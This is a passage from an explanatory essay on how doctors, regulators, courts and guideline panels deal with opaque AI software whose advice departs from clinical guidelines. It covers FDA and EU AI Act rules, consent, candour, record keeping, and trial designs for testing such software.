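The family could also sue the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, cite a legal analysis which holds that opaque algorithms make it hard to tell whether the user was careless or the software was defective. They want clinicians, hospitals and developers to share responsibility, and they think developers should have to supply the tools for investigating a case after a patient is harmed.

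### What mock jurors have decided

No court has yet given a leading judgment on a doctor who followed, or rejected, an opaque model's recommendation that conflicted with a guideline. Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how an American jury might react.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published a study in which about 2,000 American adults read about a patient who came to harm. An AI system had advised either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the system advised standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable if she had accepted it. When it advised unusual care, they did not judge her similarly less liable for rejecting it and providing standard care. Under the legal analysis above, following the standard should have been clearly legally safer for the doctor.

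In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a related situation in which a radiologist was accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Both experiments used short written cases, without expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Their results are even less applicable to England, where a judge decides nearly all negligence claims.

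If doctors expect this reaction, some may follow software to protect themselves. Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for a system they can't control. Suppose a doctor thinks option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B 20%, and the software recommends B. Choosing B only to avoid blame would be defensive medicine, but the recommendation is also evidence that B is right. If the software picks the right option 90% of the time, whether that is A or B, the chance that B is right rises from 20% to 69%. At 75% accuracy, it rises to only 43%, and A is still the better choice. A court could not easily tell whether a doctor chose B out of fear or after a calculation like this, unless she had written down her reasoning.

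### When American law counts advice software as a device

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Exempt software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, such as test results and guidelines, to support or provide recommendations to health professionals. Its maker must also intend it to let professionals "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

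This condition determines only whether the software is a device, not whether a doctor who used an opaque model was negligent. If software fails the condition, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device and can authorise it even if it is opaque. By August 2024 the agency had listed 950 authorised devices that use AI, 723 of them in radiology.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. It is guidance, so it does not bind developers or the agency. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Applied to the kinds of software in earlier sections, it gives roughly these results:

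| Software | Likely status | Could a better explanation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | Device, because it analyses a heart signal | No |
| Sepsis alert | Device, because it raises an urgent alarm | No |
| Fluid software | Device, because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency | No |
| Language model that answers doctors' non-urgent questions | Exempt if doctors can review the basis of its answers | Yes |

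The review condition rarely changes how the models whose opacity matters most at the bedside are regulated. The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

Another problem for the fluid software is that the FDA expects exempt software to offer options rather than a specific instruction. For example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids is exempt if the clinician can also review the basis for the recommendations. Since January 2026, the agency has said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate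 and the software meets the other conditions. A company would find it hard to argue that half a litre was the only appropriate option when the guideline suggests 2.1 litres.

### What independent review requires

For software that isn't meant for urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to see whether the data represent patients like theirs, how well the software performed, and whether any of the current patient's information was missing. The recommendation applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

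Most of that information describes the model in general, not the reason for a particular recommendation. But in one of the FDA's examples, general information is not enough. The software, which learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and test data, and doesn't show which key variables influenced a recommendation.

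Adding a list of influential inputs may not fix the last fault, because the list can hide the interaction behind the advice, as it did in the invented model with findings A and B. A clinician would then know the key variables but still couldn't check the logic. The FDA says clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic applied to the patient, but it doesn't specify how accurately an explanation has to describe the model. It also says developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but makes no specific recommendations about how to test this.

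The exemption suits software that applies guidelines. The FDA's examples include a program that matches a patient's record to practice guidelines for kidney failure and shows which criteria the patient meets. A doctor can review those criteria, and the program would seldom conflict with the guideline it applies. When a model departs from the guideline because of a pattern in old records, the doctor has nothing similar to review. The FDA also treats software as a device if its diagnostic recommendation depends on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

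Language models are harder to classify. At a public FDA briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. But a chatbot may cite a trial that had no influence on its answer, and it is unclear whether such a rationale counts as the "basis". The official also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some software that predicts harm within 24 hours may still qualify for exemption.

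In early September the FDA still listed the January document as its final guidance. In August the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk, evaluation and monitoring (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper changes no policy. In it, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physicians' training. Comments are due by 19 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the coming fiscal year include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI.

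### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, as adopted, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. This category covers most software sold to guide diagnosis or treatment, including Queen of Hearts. It generally doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use.

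Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so a developer can arguably comply without explaining individual recommendations.

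Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. A hospital protocol that forced staff to act on every alert would be hard to reconcile with this. But the article doesn't give a doctor the information she needs to decide whether to reject a recommendation for half a litre of fluid.

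Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but it applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that ranks emergency patients for treatment and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Most diagnostic and treatment software is high-risk because it is a medical device, which doesn't bring it within Article 86. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue might therefore have this right, but the man who received half a litre probably would not. Even where the right applies, the hospital has to explain only the software's role and the main elements of the decision, not how the model reached its output.

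The EU has also postponed these duties. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the same list, so few patients are likely to benefit from it before December 2027.

### Consent to advice that nobody can explain

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors seeking a patient's consent must disclose reasonable alternatives and any risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. In 2023 the same court held in the McCulloch case that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. If a current guideline suggests a treatment, that treatment will nearly always count as reasonable, so a doctor who plans to give half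 a litre when the guideline suggests more should normally mention the larger volume.

Montgomery concerned a failure to warn about a risk of childbirth, and it doesn't clearly require a doctor to say that an AI system was involved. But if the software is her main reason for departing from the guideline, most patients would probably want to know. She could say, "The usual advice is about two litres. Our software suggests much less, and I can't tell you why." She should add what she found when she examined the patient and which option she recommends. If he is too confused to decide and treatment can't wait, she has to act in his best interests, but she can explain afterwards.

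Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors can name a condition but not its cause. Patients agree to treatment for such conditions because they can still weigh the likely benefits and harms. The likely benefits and harms of using the fluid software are unknown, because nobody has measured whether patients do better when doctors follow it. Describing the software's accuracy in general terms doesn't give the patient this information.

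Blackman and Veerapen also use guidelines to dispute the claim that doctors can't practise diligently with unexplained software. Few doctors have read all the trials behind the guidelines they follow. But a doctor who doubts the panel's advice on beta-blockers can look up the grounds for it, which she can't do when software recommends half a litre of fluid.

### How patients react when doctor and software differ

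Telling patients that their doctor and an AI system disagree may reduce their confidence in the doctor. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reported a randomised experiment with 1,606 American adults. They imagined having a scan for lung cancer and read results from a radiologist alone or from a radiologist and an AI system. In two of the four versions, the radiologist and the AI differed. One measured a lump at 7 mm, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and advised another scan in six months. The other measured it at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15% and advised more imaging immediately.

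| Results the participant saw | Agreement with the radiologist (six-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 4.57 |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 |
| Radiologist advised more testing than AI | 4.63 |
| Radiologist advised less testing than AI | 4.01 |

Participants rated the radiologist lower only for advising less testing than the AI, and they were least likely to recommend that radiologist to family and friends. People who generally prefer more medical care agreed more with the radiologist who advised extra testing and less with the one who advised waiting. People who prefer less care disagreed with the extra testing, but they did not agree significantly more with the radiologist who advised waiting.

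The fall of about half a point is modest, and nobody in the study was facing a real diagnosis. The radiologist and the AI were also applying the same risk categories to different measurements, so neither was departing from a guideline. Still, the result suggests that software which recommends more care could pressure doctors to order tests that patients don't need, as the language models in earlier studies tended to do. The doctor who wants to give 2.1 litres when the software recommends half a litre is proposing more treatment than the software, not less. Patients might accept her decision more readily, though giving more fluid is different from doing another scan.

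In a British project funded by the Medical Protection Society Foundation, researchers wrote six consultations in which doctors used AI, and a patient panel reviewed them. The panel members said that if the doctor and the AI disagreed, they would feel anxious and wouldn't know whom to trust. They wondered why a doctor would use software and then reject its advice. In a case where a patient came to harm and there was no clear national guidance, they expected the doctor to get the blame whatever she had decided, but particularly if she had rejected the AI. These are one panel's views of written scenarios, so they don't show how common such worries are among patients.

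Doctors could avoid telling patients when they disagree with the software, but a patient who later discovers a disagreement in his records may trust them even less. It would probably help if doctors explained what they checked after seeing the software's advice. Madanay calls for research on how best to communicate such disagreements.

### Candour after harm

English healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with AI. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque models can prevent clinicians from explaining a safety incident properly.

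They illustrate this with an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who arrives in an emergency department tired, unwell and mildly confused. Software rates her risk of deterioration from sepsis as low, so senior staff see other patients first, and she develops septic shock several hours later. Investigators find that her beta-blocker had kept her heart rate down, and that the model relied heavily on heart rate. The investigators can't establish why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the company refuses to disclose how the model works.

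Ibrahim and Hudson think a meaningful explanation should include the main clinical features behind the output, the logic in medical terms, and how reliable the model is for patients with that presentation. They distinguish ordinary uncertainty, which further investigation might reduce, from opacity that a developer has built into a system. They consider it presumptively unethical to use a high-risk system that foreseeably prevents such explanations.

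The legal duty requires less than this. Staff can truthfully tell the woman that the software gave her a low score, that this delayed her care, and that nobody knows why it discounted her confusion. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that candour doesn't require certainty, so their argument is mainly ethical. The software in their example is both secret and complex, and a court could remove only the secrecy. Ibrahim and Hudson concede that SHAP and LIME can misrepresent a model, so it is unclear how the developer of a complex network could meet their standard for explaining its logic.

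The older rule would also have missed the woman, because her vital signs had not reached the usual threshold for escalation. Staff could fully explain that failure, since her beta-blocker had altered the measurements the threshold depended on. They could then change the rule for other patients on the drug. If they corrected the software for beta-blockers, they still might not know whether it would give the next confused patient a low score.

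### What to write down

A useful record makes it possible for someone else to reconstruct the decision without knowing how it turned out. For the man with the kidney infection, the doctor might write:

> 14:20. He probably has sepsis from a kidney infection, with low blood pressure and high lactate. Before seeing the software's advice, I planned to give 2.1 litres over three hours. Software version 3.2 advised half a litre, then a vasopressor, and displayed no reason. The 2026 guideline suggests at least 30 ml/kg, but this is a conditional recommendation with low certainty. Repeat ultrasound shows a strong heartbeat and no fluid on the lungs. I am giving the first litre now, and will reassess at 15:00 and stop if his breathing worsens. I told him that the software advised less and that I don't know why. He would prefer to avoid intensive care.

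The doctor records her own plan first so that a later reader can tell whether the software influenced it. The strength of the guideline's recommendation shows how much justification she would have needed to depart from it. The ultrasound result is a reason that a colleague can check, and the planned reassessment shows that she took seriously the possibility that the software was right.

If she had followed the software, she should have written in her note that it displayed no reason and that she was relying on its track record, if it had one. Adding afterwards that the man's heart had seemed weak would have made the decision look better supported than it was, and a lawyer could have compared the note with the ultrasound.

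The hospital has to keep the parts of the record that a doctor can't write down in an emergency, such as the exact inputs, any missing values and the model version. Developers may replace the model within months, and without the old version nobody can rerun the case to see whether a different heart scan would have changed the advice. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep for at least six months any logs from high-risk systems that are under their control, but families often sue years after a death.

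## How trials and guideline revisions settle a conflict

The doctor's note can't show whether 2.1 litres or half a litre was better for the man with the kidney infection, because nobody can treat one patient both ways. Researchers can give the two treatments to similar groups of patients and count the deaths in each group, without needing to know the software's reasons.

A randomised trial is expensive and may expose patients to the worse treatment, so developers usually start with cheaper tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of software for choosing heart rhythm drugs, proposes six stages. Developers build a model on old records, test it on records from other places and periods, run it silently on current patients, and study how clinicians use it. A randomised trial then compares the model with guideline-based prescribing,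 and monitoring continues after it enters routine use.

### Silent running and audits

In a silent trial, software produces advice for current patients, but clinicians don't see it. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on current patients, no better than guessing. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate silent datasets. If they had gone straight to a randomised trial, doctors would have received the faulty predictions while treating infants.

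Silent running works best for predictions that can be checked against what later happens. A team at a London children's hospital stored predictions of how long 1,052 heart patients would stay, then compared them with the actual stays, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Silent running works less well for treatment advice. A silent trial of the old pneumonia model would have confirmed that asthmatics seldom die, because doctors would have kept sending them to intensive care. Silent running also can't show how patients would do on half a litre of fluid if their doctors keep giving them two litres.

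A silent trial can show how often the software departs from the guideline, and staff can then audit those cases. Suppose software that recommends fluid treatment runs silently on 1,000 patients with sepsis and departs from the guideline for 250. Reviewers find that 50 of these departures came from data errors, such as a weight entered in pounds, and the developers fix them. Of the other 200 patients, 120 had an earlier scan showing a weak heart. The reviewers can find nothing that the remaining 80 have in common.

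The audit has removed some errors and found a possible reason for most of the remaining departures, but it can't determine whether the software was right. If the reviewers judge each departure against the guideline, they will count every one as an error, and if they use their own judgement, they may overlook the same things as the treating doctors. Hospitals also have little help in designing these silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting in such trials and no formal guidance on how to run them.

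### Why only some patients carry information

After the audit, the software and the guideline still differ for 200 of the 1,000 patients, or 20%. The other 800 would get the same treatment whichever one the doctor followed, so their outcomes can't show which is better. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, derive a general relationship for comparing two tests that guide treatment, which also applies here:

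difference across all patients = share who differ × difference among those patients

Suppose that, among patients for whom the software and the guideline disagree, 30% die under the guideline's advice and 25% die under the software's. If these patients are 20% of the total, the difference across all patients is 0.20 × 5, or one percentage point. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients.

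The table gives the numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They come from a standard formula in Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, and assume that 30% of all the patients die under the guideline:

| | Trial of all patients | Trial of patients who differ |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths under the guideline | 30% | 30% |
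| Deaths under the software's advice | 29% | 25% |
| Patients randomised | about 65,300 | about 2,500 |
| Patients screened | about 65,300 | about 12,500 |

The exact ratio is 26 rather than 25 because the death rates in the two trials differ slightly. The smaller trial has to screen five patients for each one it randomises, but it still needs about a fifth as many patients in total. When the two recommendations rarely differ, screening becomes the main burden. In a worked example comparing two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, Elzner and colleagues assume that the results differ for 8.4% of women, so a trial would have to test 9,286 women to find the 780 it needs.

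*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises several objections to randomising only patients whose results conflict. Staff would know about the conflict, which might change how they treat a patient or make them reluctant to enrol her. Patients may also be harder to recruit if they know about it, and they may differ from other patients in ways that limit how widely the trial's findings apply.

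Hot and colleagues describe a design that avoids some of these problems. The hospital would run the software on every patient but randomise whether the doctor sees its advice. Doctors who didn't see the advice wouldn't know which patients the software disagreed about. Researchers would then compare only the patients for whom the stored advice differed from the guideline. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, found that randomising before testing avoids selection bias and, with the right analysis, loses no precision. For software that gives new advice every hour, the comparison should start from the first difference, because after that the treatment changes the patient's data.

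Researchers can also analyse each direction of disagreement separately. The software might be right when it recommends less fluid than the guideline and wrong when it recommends more, and a single average would hide this.

### Trials in breast cancer

The best-known trial of this kind, MINDACT, tested a score based on 70 genes in a breast tumour. The score isn't a neural network, but it often contradicted the usual assessment of whether a patient needed chemotherapy. According to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*, the trial enrolled 6,693 patients in nine European countries. Patients got chemotherapy if both methods rated them high risk and went without it if both rated them low risk. If the methods disagreed, patients were randomly assigned to get chemotherapy or not.

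The trial mainly tested whether patients could safely skip chemotherapy if only the usual assessment put them at high risk. This group had 1,550 patients. Of those who skipped it, 94.7% were alive after five years without distant spread of the cancer, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above the 92% target. Chemotherapy was associated with a gain of about 1.5 percentage points, but *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that this comparison was underpowered. The paper also weighs the possible gain against the rates of severe heart failure and leukaemia from chemotherapy, about 0.5% each.

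After eight years of follow-up, chemotherapy was associated with a five-point benefit in patients aged 50 or under and no benefit in older patients, although the trial was not designed to compare age groups. These results supported using the gene score for older patients and the usual assessment for younger ones. The American Society of Clinical Oncology then advised against using the gene test in younger patients.

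A Swedish trial applied a similar idea to AI. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used software to score the mammograms of 59,354 women. They invited women whom radiologists had cleared but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. They then randomly assigned half of the 1,315 women who agreed to take part to an MRI scan. They scored 45 women for each one they randomised, because high scores were uncommon and only a third of those invited accepted.

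Among the 559 women who had the scan, doctors found 36 cancers that the radiologists had not detected on the mammograms. This shows the software had detected a real signal, but some of these cancers might have been found in time anyway. The trial's main outcome is therefore the number of advanced cancers in each group over 27 months, which Salim and colleagues had not yet reported.

The MASAI trial instead randomised all comers, comparing AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. It included 105,915 women, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. ReachMD reports a ratio of 0.88 for cancers that appeared between screening rounds, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but such cancers could have become anywhere from about a third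 rarer to somewhat more common. The estimate was imprecise despite the trial's size because these cancers are rare and most women would have had the same result either way.

### Ethics, overrides and updates

An ethics committee will normally allow a trial only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The sepsis panel's fluid advice is only conditional, so a trial of smaller volumes is easy to defend. A trial of software that sometimes delays antimicrobials in septic shock would be much harder to approve, because the panel strongly recommends giving them immediately. If nobody can ethically test the alternative, the evidence behind that recommendation may stay weak.

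Doctors in a trial must also be free to override the software, which can make the trial uninformative. Walker, French and colleagues (2023) randomised 17,427 hospital admissions in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*. In the intervention group, a model identified children at high risk of blood clots, and a specialist reviewed their records and recommended preventive drugs where appropriate. Clots occurred in 0.9% of this group and 0.7% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain.

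The model predicted clots fairly well, but the treating teams followed only 74 of the specialists' 287 recommendations. At the clot rate among high-risk children in the control group, about four of those 74 patients would have had a clot. Even a drug that prevented every clot would therefore have reduced the rate by only about 0.5 per 1,000 admissions, while Walker and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a reduction of four per 1,000. The result is weak evidence on whether following the model would help.

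In the fluid example, if doctors followed the software for only a quarter of the patients for whom it disagrees with the guideline, the five-point benefit would shrink to 1.25 points and the trial would need 16 times as many patients. Leaving out the patients whose doctors overrode the software would not solve this, because doctors choose when to override it and the remaining patients would no longer be a random group.

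Updates cause a different problem, because a trial may take years and developers may want to replace the model within months. The review of heart rhythm drugs recommends locking the model before silent testing and specifying in the trial protocol how any updates will work. If a new version appears after the trial, researchers can run it on the trial's stored records. The records of patients for whom the old version disagreed with the guideline can help to evaluate the new version fairly, because those patients' treatment was assigned at random. But the trial has no randomised evidence about patients for whom only the new version departs from the guideline.

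A good result may also fail to transfer to another hospital. If the software differs from the guideline for only 8% of patients there, a five-point benefit among them averages only 0.4 points across all patients. The benefit among those patients may change too if the software departs from the guideline for different reasons, such as missing data. A short silent run at the new hospital would show how often it does so, and an audit might show why.

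### What a panel can do with a successful model

Suppose a trial shows that fewer patients die when doctors follow the fluid software, although nobody can explain its advice. A guideline panel could respond in three ways.

A guideline panel could cite a trial of fluid-dosing software as evidence for giving some patients less fluid, without recommending the software. The sepsis panel did something similar when it mentioned the OVISS vasopressin rule beside its own members' doses. Doctors would learn that the usual volume is sometimes too much, but not which patients should get less, so most of the benefit might be lost.

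The panel could instead recommend the software itself. This would preserve the benefit seen in the trial and give the doctor a published reason to follow the software's advice, which is that patients treated this way survived more often. She still couldn't tell whether a particular patient was an exception. The recommendation would also favour hospitals that can afford the product, and the panel would have to decide after each update whether the recommendation still applied.

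Finally, the panel could extract a simple rule, such as the audit's suggestion to give half a litre if an earlier scan showed a weak heart. Suppose this rule covers 60% of the patients for whom the software and the guideline differ, and the software's advice lowered deaths by seven points among them and by two points among the rest. The average is still five points, and the rule would keep 4.2 of them, or 84% of the benefit. Any doctor could apply the rule and dispute it. However, with 1,500 patients in one group and 1,000 in the other, the trial would be too small to show that the two effects really differ. The rule would also reduce fluid for any patients with weak hearts for whom the software had recommended the usual volume, which the trial didn't test.

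No guideline panel appears to have adopted a treatment rule extracted from an opaque model. The nearest equivalent is what *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* calls "AI biomarkers", features of tissue or other medical data whose importance AI analysis reveals. Doctors could measure such a feature without the original model only if researchers could define it in ordinary terms.

### AI tests that guidelines already name

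Some guideline panels have recommended AI tools. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, added the ArteraAI Prostate Test to its prostate cancer guideline in 2024. The test combines images of a patient's biopsy with clinical data to predict how the cancer will develop and whether certain treatments will help. The NCCN's traditional risk groups rely on a physical examination, a blood test and a pathologist's grade. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, the 2022 paper behind the test, calls these groups' performance suboptimal.

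UroToday's *MMAI model risk stratification for NCCN guidelines* traces the recommendation to stored biopsies and records from five randomised trials. Because those patients were randomly assigned to treatment, this evidence avoids the confounding that affected the vasopressin study. But it is weaker than evidence from a trial in which the score guides treatment. Urology Times (2024), drawing on a company news release, reports that the NCCN rated the evidence as level IB and the recommendation as category 2A, which means the panel agreed on it despite lower-level evidence. The 2026 edition still included the test, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026).

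The NCCN accepted evidence about prediction for breast cancer risk. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the 2026 edition classifies women from age 35 as at increased risk if their five-year risk, informed by AI analysis of mammograms, is 1.7% or more. Targeted Oncology (2026) describes an analysis of 245,344 mammograms in which 5.9% of women whom the AI rated as high risk developed breast cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% of those at average risk. Grouping women by breast density alone showed little difference, with rates of 3.2% and 2.7%.

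These figures show that the software can rank women by risk, but not that acting on the ranking helps them. DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening* describes the 1.7% threshold in terms of the Gail model, an older risk calculator, and says only that doctors should "consider" an extra MRI scan for women above it. It notes that most women over about 58 exceed this threshold. CURE (2026) reported in September that researchers were still studying whether extra imaging based on AI scores improves outcomes.

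Diabetic eye screening was an easier case. The current American standards, the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, neuropathy, and foot care* (2026), recommend retinal photography for people who can't see an eye specialist in person, and AI can interpret the images, according to Diabetes Education Services' *Taking A New Look at Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. Knowt's *ADA Standards of Care 2025*, a set of study notes, reports that the previous edition accepted authorised AI systems if the clinic could refer patients for care, and graded the evidence B. AEYE Health, which sells one such system, says the 2026 edition also endorses them.

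The evidence here is mainly about accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports that the AI system IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Accuracy matters more here than for the fluid software, because specialists can check the diagnosis, and the treatment that follows is already established. The AI also applies the guideline's definition of the disease instead of contradicting it. But Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* warns that regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee a system is ready for routine use.

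Panels can also disagree about the same AI tool. During a colonoscopy, computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctor can look at each one. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) reviewed 44 randomised trials of the software (Jennings, 2025, *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy*) but made no recommendation. The Hospitalist reports that a panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* collaborated on the same evidence review and recommended against the software. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy also drew on the BMJ project's evidence (*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*) but issued a weak recommendation in favour.

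The panels had many trials, but these mostly showed that the software finds more polyps, not that fewer patients get cancer or die of it. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths as very low. The ESGE thought a small, uncertain reduction in cancer was worth finding more polyps and doing more follow-up procedures, while the BMJ panel concluded the opposite. Explaining how the software recognises a polyp would not have resolved this disagreement. The AGA plans to update its guideline within one to two years of publication, as more evidence on patient outcomes becomes available.
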